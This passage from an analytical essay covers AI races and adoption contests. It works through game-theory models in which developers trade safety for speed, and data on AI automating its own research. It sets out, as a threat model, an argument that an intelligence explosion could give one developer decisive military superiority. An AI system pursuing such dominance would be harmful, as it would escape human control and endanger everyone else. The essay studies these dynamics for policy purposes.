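AI has all three. Ding and Dafoe consider infrastructure the most important, because the gains will spread widely and slowly and private investors cannot capture most of them. The cumulative effect depends on the application. A lead in image recognition for reconnaissance is hard to keep because the software builds on open civilian research, while a complex weapon containing AI is harder to copy. Dependency gets most of the attention, largely because of chips. Export controls that deny chipmaking equipment to China exploit that dependency, but they can also shift sales from American firms, which held about half of the world market, to European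 and Japanese competitors.

Racing makes the most sense for cumulative assets, where being first helps a state stay first. A state benefits from an infrastructure asset by getting its firms and armed services to use the technology and share what they learn.

A government that mixes up the three can hurt itself. In 1986 the United States treated the whole machine-tool industry as strategic and negotiated limits on imports from Japan and other countries. The limits held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain that were reducing American dependence on Japan. Meanwhile the Pentagon overlooked Avtex, the only producer of a rayon fibre used in missiles and rockets, until the company announced in 1988 that it was closing. Ding and Dafoe offer these cases as illustrations, not as proof of the theory.

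### Ding's theory of how great powers rise

Ding extended the argument to whole economies in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues against the "leading sector" theory, in which a country rises by dominating innovation in a few new industries. Wellisz recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity* (2024) that this idea fed American fears of Japan in the 1980s, when Japan led in consumer electronics and semiconductors. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) describes Ding's alternative, which distinguishes innovation capacity, the ability to produce inventions new to the world, from diffusion capacity, the ability to spread them through the economy. Ding thinks analysts should give more weight to diffusion capacity.

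He tests the theory on three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain gained its lead because mechanisation spread across many industries. Mechanics' institutes gave evening lectures, and a large class of engineers connected scientists with entrepreneurs. In the second, Germany had the celebrated chemists, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts. In the third, Japan dominated important new industries but used computers less widely than the United States, which had nearly twice as many per person from 2000 to 2005.

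According to Ding, the winners all had "skill infrastructure", meaning education and training that produce many competent engineers. He told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that he is asking how technology could have brought about Britain's economic leadership, if technology was the main cause. He does not claim to explain everything about Britain's rise.

In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a collection of reviews with a reply by Ding, the reviewers largely accept that diffusion deserves more attention. Their doubts are mostly about whether the theory can guide anyone before the outcome is known.

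The political scientist Daniel Drezner objects that analysts can recognise a general-purpose technology only in hindsight. Ding replies that they can detect one early, for example by counting how many classes of patents use its vocabulary. Drezner also thinks the theory leaves out politics, because few politicians will have a reason to act in time if a shift in power begins decades before anyone can see it. Ding answers that politicians can at least use the theory to see what to avoid, such as turning away Chinese students who would enlarge America's supply of AI engineers.

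Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen find it unclear which institutions make diffusion succeed. This is a serious problem for prediction, because calling a country's training system effective because technology spread there is circular. Ding concedes that he does not specify the right institutional arrangement. He says its function has stayed the same as its form changed from evening lectures to computer science degrees.

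David Kang thinks Japan failed to catch up mainly because it had far fewer people than the United States and did not reform its economy. China has four times the American population, so it could match total American output with only a quarter of the output per person. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, partly because a large population uses up resources that a state could otherwise spend on power abroad. He puts China's economy at around 65 percent of the American one, which works out to about 16 percent of American output per person. China is therefore fairly close to the United States in total output, which is Kang's measure, but far behind in output per person.

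### Does the argument hold if AI spreads faster than electricity?

AI has reached users very quickly. OODA Loop's *Uneven geographic and enterprise AI adoption* reports that 40 percent of American employees used AI at work in 2025, double the share in 2023. Electricity took more than 30 years to reach farm households, but AI needed no new wires because people could use it on computers and phones they already had, by typing or speaking. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, 62 percent of Americans reported using generative AI at work or in their personal lives by May 2026. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history, although it mostly compares AI with consumer electronics.

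These figures are weak evidence against a long delay, because they count anyone who uses AI, however rarely. Historians date the electrification of American industry by the share of factory horsepower that came from electricity. Someone who occasionally asks a chatbot a question is like a factory owner who installed electric lamps but kept the steam engine. If 40 percent of employees use AI for one-twentieth of their working hours and finish those tasks in 20 percent less time, the saving is 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.4 percent, of all working hours.

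Ding distrusts surveys even more. In a 2026 interview with UBS, a Swiss bank, he called claims that 90 percent of businesses in a sector are "using AI" close to meaningless, since respondents interpret the question differently and exaggerate. He prefers to track which sectors advertise for machine-learning engineers and how many tokens, the small units of text that models process, each sector pays for. Token counts are imperfect too, because people can waste tokens. He also thinks Chinese companies are less willing than American ones to pay for language models and that China lags in cloud computing and digital records. If he is right, excellent Chinese models would not by themselves give China a lead in using AI.

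Even so, 40 years may be too long. Ding and Dafoe cite evidence that newer general-purpose technologies have taken less time to raise productivity. A shorter delay would not undermine the rest of their theory, but it would make a lead in adoption more valuable while it lasted. Suppose that AI use in two rival countries follows the same S-shaped (logistic) curve and one country is five years ahead. The largest gap between them is the hyperbolic tangent tanh(*rd*/4), where *d* is the lead in years and *r* is the steepness of the curve. If use takes 40 years to climb from 10 to 90 percent, *r* is 0.11 and the gap never exceeds 14 percentage points. If it takes 10 years, *r* is 0.44 and the same five-year lead produces a gap of up to 50 points, which leaves the laggard much weaker for a time.

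Wei and Solingen raise the more radical possibility that AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers and could drive its own diffusion. An AI that could write software, retrain staff and redesign procedures would supply some of the engineering skill that Ding considers scarce. Ding does not address this possibility in his reply.

The answer depends on how much of the delay AI can remove. Forty years from 2012 would be 2052, which leaves 26 years from 2026. Assume that the remaining steps follow one another and that AI makes some of them ten times faster:

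| Share of the remaining delay that AI can speed up | Years left | End of the wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 2052 |
| Half | 14 | 2040 |
| Nine-tenths | 5 | 2031 |

AI can probably speed up work on software and training materials. Power stations, procurement rules and officers who defend their authority are harder to speed up. If these slower parts account for half the delay, 13 years of it would remain even if AI were infinitely fast. If they account for very little, engineers matter less, the best models and the most computing power matter more, and Ding's advice to concentrate on diffusion becomes much less convincing.

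### When "adoption contest" is the better term

In an adoption contest, rivals try to put a technology to wide and effective use, and the one that invents it first may not win. Five questions help to tell such a contest from a race:

| Question | Adoption contest | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the advantage come from? | Use across many units or industries | Possession of one working system |
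| What holds a latecomer back? | Skills, organisation, procurement | The invention itself, or a supply the leader controls |
| How long is the lead? | Much shorter than the time needed to put the technology to use | At least as long as that time |
| What does second place bring? | Most of the benefit, somewhat later | Little |
| Who adapts the technology to each task? | Engineers and users | Largely the AI itself |

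Suppose one army gets access to a better language model six months before its rival, and each needs about ten years to rebuild its logistics around such models. If the rival manages the rebuilding in nine years, it finishes first despite starting late. "Race" is the wrong word for this case because it encourages spending on the six-month lead rather than on the ten years of rebuilding. The proposed American AI Arsenal has a similar limitation, since it would supply computing power but the forces would still have to train people and change procedures to use it well.

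The answers will sometimes differ. An army can be in a military race over an autonomous weapon that depends on years of secret engineering and in an adoption contest over its office software. If the benefits cross borders freely, as with published medical research, there may be no contest. Being first also matters when the prize is prestige, an exception Ding (2023) made in testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. The last question matters most for AGI, because a system that could install itself throughout an economy might turn a lead of months into a large advantage before a rival could respond.

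## Modelling a race to be first to transformative AI

If being first to transformative AI brings a large advantage, each developer must decide how much safety to give up for speed. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this decision as a game simple enough to solve by hand. Several later models build on this game or relax its assumptions, and some of its conclusions change as a result.

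### The rules of the game

In the game, *n* teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ* with every value equally likely, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The other teams never finish their AIs, so their precautions don't affect this risk.

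A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster. Enmity is how much more a team values its own success than a rival's, 1 − (1 − *e*) = *e*, so it need not involve hatred. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) calls the same quantity the winner's advantage in a model of states.

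The number *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. A team that drops all its precautions gains at most one point. If *μ* is 0.5, that is enough to overtake any team that keeps its precautions. If *μ* is 10, most pairs of teams are more than one point apart, so the weaker team in those pairs cannot catch up by taking risks.

Suppose there are two teams, *μ* and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.75, it wins 72 percent of the time and its expected payoff rises to 0.54, while its rival's falls to 0.28. The rival then has a reason to cut its own safety, and the cuts continue until they reach a Nash equilibrium.

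### How much safety each team chooses

Armstrong and colleagues solve the game under three assumptions about what the teams know.

**Nobody knows any team's capability.** All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε/μ*. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s − s*(1 − *e*) = *se*, so the team gains *εse/μ*. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it *ε/n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

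*se/μ* = 1/*n*, so *s = μ/(ne)*

Safety can't exceed 1, so the full answer is *s* = min(1, *μ/(ne)*).

**Each team knows only its own capability.** Stronger teams can now be safer. If there are two teams and safety is proportional to capability, *s = kc*, a team's score is (1 − *k*)*c*. Lowering its safety by *ε* lets it overtake a rival whose capability is up to *ε*/(1 − *k*) higher than its own. The rival falls in that band with probability *ε*/((1 − *k*)*μ*), and overtaking it is worth *kce*. The expected loss is *ε* times *c/μ*, the probability that the rival is weaker and would have lost anyway. Setting the expected gain equal to this loss gives *ke* = 1 − *k*, or *k* = 1/(1 + *e*). With *n* teams, each has *n* − 1 rivals to overtake, and the result is *s* = min(1, *c*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*e*)).

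**Every team knows every capability.** To overtake a leader who is ahead by *Δ* and has safety *s*, the runner-up has to lower its own safety to just under *s − Δ*, which is also its expected payoff from overtaking. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore has no reason to overtake if *s − Δ* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *Δ/e*. The leader chooses the highest safety that satisfies this, min(1, *Δ/e*). At *e* = 1, a leader who is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety of 0.2, and disaster is 80 percent likely. If the two teams are equally capable, disaster is certain.

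The average risk follows from the winner's average safety. For two teams with *μ* = 1:

| What the teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Average disaster risk, *e* = 1 | Average disaster risk, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | *μ/(ne)* | 50% | 0% |
| Their own capability | *c*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*e*) | 67% | 56% |
| Every capability | *Δ/e* | 67% | 42% |

In the second row, the winner is the more capable of two random teams, with an average capability of 2/3. At *e* = 1 it chooses a safety level equal to half its capability, so its AI is safe one time in three. In the third row, the average gap between the teams is 1/3, so the winner's AI is again safe one time in three.

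These percentages are not forecasts. The 0 percent, for example, holds only if any team willing to accept the delay can make its AI completely safe. If the best known precautions worked only 80 percent of the time, the risk could not fall below 20 percent, however friendly the teams were.

The race also harms the teams themselves. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, gives a team's expected payoff as *S/n* + (*n* − 1)(1 − *e*)*S/n*, where *S* is the winner's average safety. For two teams at *e* = 1, this is *S*/2. Each team's expected payoff would be 0.5 if both were completely safe, but it is 0.25 when neither has any information and 0.17 in the other two cases.

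### Why more rivals, enmity and information can raise the risk

Enmity raises the risk because it makes losing worse, so a team will accept more danger to avoid it.

Additional teams raise the risk because a precaution benefits a team only if it wins. Each team wins half the time when there are two equal teams and a fifth of the time when there are five, but the precaution slows it down just as much. With five teams and *μ* = 1, the three risks are 80, 83 and 83 percent at *e* = 1, and 60, 72 and 67 percent at *e* = 0.5. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found a related effect in a model of a whole industry (*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, 2026), where splitting a fixed pool of resources among more developers moves resources toward speed.

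More teams make the race safer, however, if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. At *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0 to 1.3 percent. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

The least intuitive result is that information can increase the danger. A team that knows nothing about its capability cannot tell whether it needs to take risks, so it takes moderate risk or none. Once it learns that it is weak, it has little to lose by cutting corners on safety. The abstract of *Racing to the precipice* says that the more the teams know, the greater the danger. The model supports the narrower claim that knowing nothing is never more dangerous than the alternatives. At *e* = 0.5, the table shows less risk when every team knows all the teams' capabilities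 (42 percent) than when each knows only its own (56 percent), because a runner-up that can see it is far behind stops competing, which lets the leader be careful.

When enmity is high and skill matters more, public knowledge becomes the most dangerous condition. For two teams at *e* = 1, raising *μ* from 1 to 10 lowers the risk from 67 to 1.3 percent if capabilities are private, but only to 9.7 percent if they are public. Under private knowledge, a dangerous team wins only if both teams are weak, which is rare when *μ* is large, whereas under public knowledge the teams only need to be close in capability.

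### Races without a certain or single winner

In the original game the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, make the outcome uncertain. Two states compete, and a state whose score is higher by some lead wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

They call *m* decisiveness. A team with a lead of 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 73 percent if *m* is 10, and 99 percent if *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes the two-team version of the original.

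More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. Public knowledge of capabilities can calm states that learn they are far apart, but alarm states that learn they are close. In an example with *μ* = 1.44 and enmity 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until decisiveness, *m*, reaches 6, where a lead of 0.1 wins 65 percent of the time. Above that, it is riskier. Emery-Xu and colleagues infer that openness is safer early on, when nobody knows which research will work, and that secrecy is safer near the end of the race.

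They illustrate both effects with Cold War cases. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles quickly. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Accurate information might have slowed this build-up. It had the opposite effect when the launch of the satellite Sputnik showed that the Soviet programme was further along than the Americans had thought, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed American satellite project.

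The cases support the claim that beliefs about a rival change how hard a government competes, but they are weaker evidence about safety. The missile build-up was an ordinary arms race with no finish line, and neither case shows how many precautions anyone dropped. The atomic bomb is a closer match. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily and working in secret. But it had also entered the war in December 1941, so it's hard to say how much decisiveness contributed to the change.

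Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, since states often run dangerous tests before anyone has won. If the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, each state still bears the full disadvantage of its own precautions, but half of their effect depends on the other state winning. When two states with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1 know nothing about capabilities and the higher score always wins, the risk rises from 50 to 75 percent, so the original model is too optimistic on this point.

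Another simplification is that the only reward comes at the end. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams need many rounds of development to win, and a team that ignores safety saves money and moves faster. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes how teams also earn income during the race, sharing a market in each round in proportion to their speed. The longer the race lasts, the less the final prize matters compared with this income. That does not necessarily favour caution, because an unsafe team that is 1.5 times as fast as a safe one collects 60 percent of the market in every round.

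### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), shows how better safety research can do harm. In its model, two states decide in each period whether to deploy a technology or wait until they understand it better. A state's knowledge rises by chance from level 1 to level 3, where it can deploy the technology without risk. Before then, it can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build or, at level 2, a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the more powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also carries a higher risk of a disaster, which would hurt the rival as well.

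Improving safety makes each deployment of the powerful version less dangerous, but it can also lead states to deploy that version when they would otherwise have waited. Economists call this second effect risk compensation.

In one example, enmity is 0.3, one state starts at level 2 and the other at level 1, and deploying the weaker version carries a 5 percent risk of disaster. Stafford and colleagues find that the states change their behaviour when the risk from deploying the powerful version is about 20 percent, and again when it is about 17 percent. The last column of the table comes from solving the model with the other values in their example. Each state has a 25 percent chance of gaining a level in each period, and a deployment has no effect 50 percent of the time at level 1 and 5 percent of the time at level 2.

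| Risk each time a state deploys its most powerful version | What the states do | Risk over the whole race |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, both deploy the weaker version | 4% |
| 18% | The leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits; if the laggard catches up, both deploy the powerful version | 9% |
| 16% | Both always deploy the most powerful version they can | 17% |

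Researchers who reduced the risk of a single deployment from 22 to 16 percent would more than quadruple the risk of the whole race. Even if they reduced the risk of a single deployment to just over 5 percent, the lowest value the example allows, the risk of the whole race would be about 5 percent, still slightly higher than before they started. These are best-case figures, because Stafford and colleagues assume that the states settle into the least dangerous equilibrium.

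The effect occurs only if the rivals had been holding back. If enmity is high enough, they are already deploying the most powerful version, so making it safer reduces the risk. Lower enmity, by contrast, never makes the race more dangerous in this model.

In the original game with public capabilities, a tie guarantees disaster. In this model, a tie can be safer than a gap, because a laggard that catches up can deploy the same technology with a better understanding of it. A laggard that is desperate to win and has a reasonable chance of success with its inferior technology will gamble, and the leader may then take more risks to finish first. If enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard waits, and catching up increases the risk. Hatz cites the paper for the dangers of closely matched competitors, which is only half of this result. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and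 Trager (2022) consider a deal in which the laggard promises not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some experimental evidence about laggards. In the experiment, 338 people played a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end if they won or tied, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent.

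Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. People chose unsafe development about equally often when the maximum risk was 60 percent and when it was 90 percent. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind.

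The evidence that people copy their opponents is fairly strong, but the evidence about falling behind is weaker. In the fullest analyses, the effect of position was statistically significant in one version (*p* = 0.048) but not in another (*p* = 0.113). The setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment can't show how people behave when a disaster would harm everyone.

### Is safety only a cost?

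In the score *c − s*, each point of safety lowers a team's score by one point. Suppose it lowers the score by *k* points instead. Ranking teams by *c − ks* gives the same order as ranking them by *c/k − s*, so lowering *k* has exactly the same effect as raising *μ*. For two teams with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, halving *k* from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk from 50 percent to 0 if no team knows any capabilities (even its own), from 67 to 33 percent if capabilities are private, and from 67 to 42 percent if they are public.

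If safety doesn't reduce a team's chance of winning, every team chooses complete safety and the problem disappears. Some precautions are probably like this. An AI that reliably does what its users ask is both safer and easier to sell, and a developer with a reputation for accidents may lose customers. But teams would adopt such precautions even if they weren't worried about disaster, so the *s* in the model is better understood as the additional tests and delays that reduce the risk of disaster but don't help the team win. The objection therefore narrows the problem but doesn't remove it.

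A team that loses less ground by taking precautions becomes more careful. Stafford and colleagues raise a different question. In their model, safety research makes the most powerful version less dangerous without reducing the ground a state loses by being cautious, so states are tempted to deploy that version.

### Choosing more than once

In the original game, each team chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to what the others do. Real developers can slow down when a danger becomes apparent, or speed up when a rival does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a constant fraction *g* of the firms' maximum speed. While the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research, a disaster may occur that permanently ends both firms' profits. Firms can race (develop at full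 speed) or pace (keep level with safety research).

Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profit, and *β* the rate at which its rival's capability lowers it. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α − β*). If the rate of disaster is lower than this, the risk is worth it to them, and they race. If the rate of disaster is higher than (1 − *g*)*α*, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Between the two values, both racing and pacing are equilibria.

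One of their examples has *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, which makes the two values 0.5 and 1. Each firm gets 0.40 if both pace. If both race, each gets 0.43 when the rate of disaster is a constant 0.3, and 0.34 when it is 0.9. At 0.9, both firms would do better if both paced, but a leader that slowed down alone would get slightly less than if it raced. This is a trust dilemma, whereas the original game is closer to a prisoner's dilemma. The ability to respond to a rival makes restraint possible, but only if the danger is large enough. The firms also count only their own lost profits, so a risk too small to restrain them could still be far too large for everyone else.

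*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, fear of a shared catastrophe does not restrain the racers at all, because each faces the same danger whether it goes first or second. The two results differ mainly over whether one side's restraint makes that side safer, which depends on whether the rival would slow down in response or go ahead regardless.

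Repeated choice also changes the value of information. In the one-off games, a team that learns about its rival can discover how desperate its own position is. When firms can respond to each other, the same knowledge lets them detect that a rival has stopped pacing. Fudenberg and Koh model secrecy as a delay between developing a capability and deploying it where the rival can see it. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes cheating more tempting.

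With the numbers above and a disaster rate of 0.9, the firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is shorter than about 0.6 units of time. In that time, a firm developing at full speed would more than triple its profit if its rival stood still. If the disaster rate is below 0.5, no delay is short enough, and if it is above 1, the firms can sustain pacing whatever the delay. Openness makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium however short the delay is.

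## Estimating how much the winner would gain

The race models take the winner's advantage as given, but anyone applying them has to estimate it. A singularitarian race makes sense only if the prize is large, goes to one party and lasts. No one has won such a prize with AI, so the estimate depends on how strongly one believes each step in the argument that AI could provide one.

That argument starts from an intelligence explosion, which lets a developer with a small head start pull far ahead. In the version Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out, the leader's AI then brings it a much stronger economy, better technology and finally military superiority, which the leader uses before anyone catches up.

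### How a short lead could become a large one

Suppose two developers follow the same path four months apart, and the capability of their AI doubles every four months. The leader is always one doubling ahead, so its AI is twice as capable. This ratio stays constant over time under any steady exponential growth, however fast.

The ratio widens only if the doublings get shorter. Let the first take 4 months and each later one 20 percent less time than the last, so 3.2 months, 2.56 months and so on. The first *n* doublings then take 20(1 − 0.8ⁿ) months. Solving for *n* at month *t* and at month *t* − 4 gives the number of doublings each developer has completed, and the ratio between them is

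((24 − *t*)/(20 − *t*))^3.1

The table compares this with steady growth and with growth that slows down:

| Month | Each doubling takes 20% longer than the last | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 1.7 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 1.6 | 2 | 9 |
| 19 | 1.5 | 2 | 150 |

The lead in time never changes. The follower reaches the leader's month-19 level at month 23, so the leader has four months to use its 150-fold advantage.

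The growth in the last column also cannot continue for long, because the formula gives infinite capability at month 20. By month 19 a doubling takes six days, and developers would have to design, test and install much better AI every week. Something would slow them down before then. If the leader and the follower both eventually went back to four-month doublings, the ratio would fall to 2 once the follower had gone through the same burst of progress. If both instead kept the pace the leader reached at month 16, the ratio would settle at about 22.

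### Is AI research speeding itself up?

AI is doing a rapidly growing share of its developers' work, according to their own figures. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the newest model as without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI. The average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4-fold speed-up.

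Claude does best when someone else sets the goal. In one experiment, teams of Claude agents studied how a weak AI model could supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the worst and best expected results, while two human researchers had closed 23 percent in about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

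In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February, and does none of it without human involvement. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude examine how staff carried them out. A separate copy of Claude then rated the degree of automation, so the index relies on Claude's assessment of its own contribution.

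OpenAI's researchers also use far more AI than they used to. The blogger Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August.

Heavy use of AI does not by itself shorten the time AI capabilities take to double. Anthropic reports that the length of task AI models can complete now doubles about every four months, down from every seven months earlier. But the examples it gives from its own models are tasks of about 4 minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that, which is a doubling every 2.7 months in the first year and every four months in the second. Three rough figures cannot establish a slowdown, but they don't show the continuing acceleration that a growing lead requires.

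Outside economists have tried to measure the feedback directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress if developers stopped adding people and computing power. It cites estimates that staff at leading companies is currently growing two- to threefold a year, and the stock of AI chips more than threefold.

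AI algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while the resources devoted to research have also roughly tripled. Research gets harder as it advances, so effort must triple each time efficiency triples to keep up the pace. Tripling efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, by about 7 points. For progress to sustain itself, a 7-point improvement in AI must triple research effort without new staff or chips, which requires each point to increase effort by about 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has added about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, so 7 points would not quite double research effort. They conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration has not begun, though the gain per point has been rising.

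This conclusion depends heavily on the growth rates assumed. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. With that figure and the same tripling of resources, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, and the feedback would already be strong enough. But OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing used for internal coding AI grew a hundredfold in six months. If research resources have been growing much faster than threefold, the threshold is higher than 15 percent. In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, two of the economists call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

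An analyst also cannot infer the answer from the speed of progress. In the simple model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), more productive research can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying. Self-amplification depends on whether the feedback from better AI outweighs the growing difficulty of further discoveries.

### What could end an acceleration

AI can speed up some parts of its own development much more than others. Suppose two steps of training use the same amount of computing power, and AI cuts the amount needed for one of them by a factor of a hundred. The total falls by only about half, because the other step needs as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect such bottlenecks to produce growth spurts that later stall. Some methods are also close to a natural limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, using the rest can at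 most double its speed.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, and notes a common view that agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit, the easiest improvements. Anthropic replies that most progress in AI comes from many small improvements, which Claude is good at making, and that choosing a direction is only a single-digit percentage of the work. If people keep 5 percent of the work and AI does the rest instantly, research becomes 20 times faster. That would be an enormous change, but by itself it wouldn't make research keep accelerating.

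Money could ease some of the other limits. A company with better AI earns more revenue, which it can use to buy more chips and data for itself. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic feedback to work more slowly than the feedback through algorithms.

Even a long acceleration might improve AI at only some tasks. AI improves most easily at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as optimising code, and the same methods may do little to help it run a shipyard or plan a military campaign. A developer with a huge lead in AI research could therefore have only a modest military lead.

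### How leads leak

If rivals can copy the leader, the leader won't keep the gains to itself. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that AI knowledge leaks so readily that a leader who speeds up often speeds up its competitors too. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The company revealed little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind.

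Rivals can also use distillation, training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Espionage would give a rival even more than distillation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the highest level would stop a determined operation by a powerful state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, and they could not reach the top levels in a few months.

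The measured gaps between developers are small. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the best closed model 3.3 percent ahead of the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, as of March 2026, up from 0.5 percent in August 2024. On Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, Anthropic's top model was rated 1,503, Alibaba's 1,449 and DeepSeek's 1,424. Under the standard formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Anthropic's answer to Alibaba's about 58 percent of the time and to DeepSeek's about 61 percent.

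These scores do not convert into months, and they probably understate the gap that matters in a race. Voters who ask everyday questions may not notice which model is better at AI research. The ratings also leave out unreleased models, and Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview before its release.

A leader could use the same secrecy to slow the leaks. If it kept its best models for internal use, rivals could not distil them or learn from a public release that a new method worked. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the finest circuits on chips. They think AI is different because those leads depend on factories and manufacturing experience. But advanced AI runs on chips that only those circuit-printing machines can make, so a rival that copies an algorithm may still lack the computing power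 to exploit it.

Leakage matters most when progress accelerates. In the right-hand column of the table, a follower that steals models to cut its delay from four months to one reduces the leader's advantage at month 19 from 150-fold to 9-fold. The follower would have to steal repeatedly, because an old copy loses value quickly.

Arbel and Tokson accept that self-improving AI could produce a lasting lead, but they doubt that its returns would be exponential. They expect competitors to catch up soon after their own systems start to improve themselves. Even exponential returns would not widen a lead, so the condition for a lasting lead is harder to meet than they suggest. But if growth were faster than exponential, a follower on the same path would fall further behind until the leader ran into a limit, such as a shortage of chips or electricity.

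### From better AI to domination

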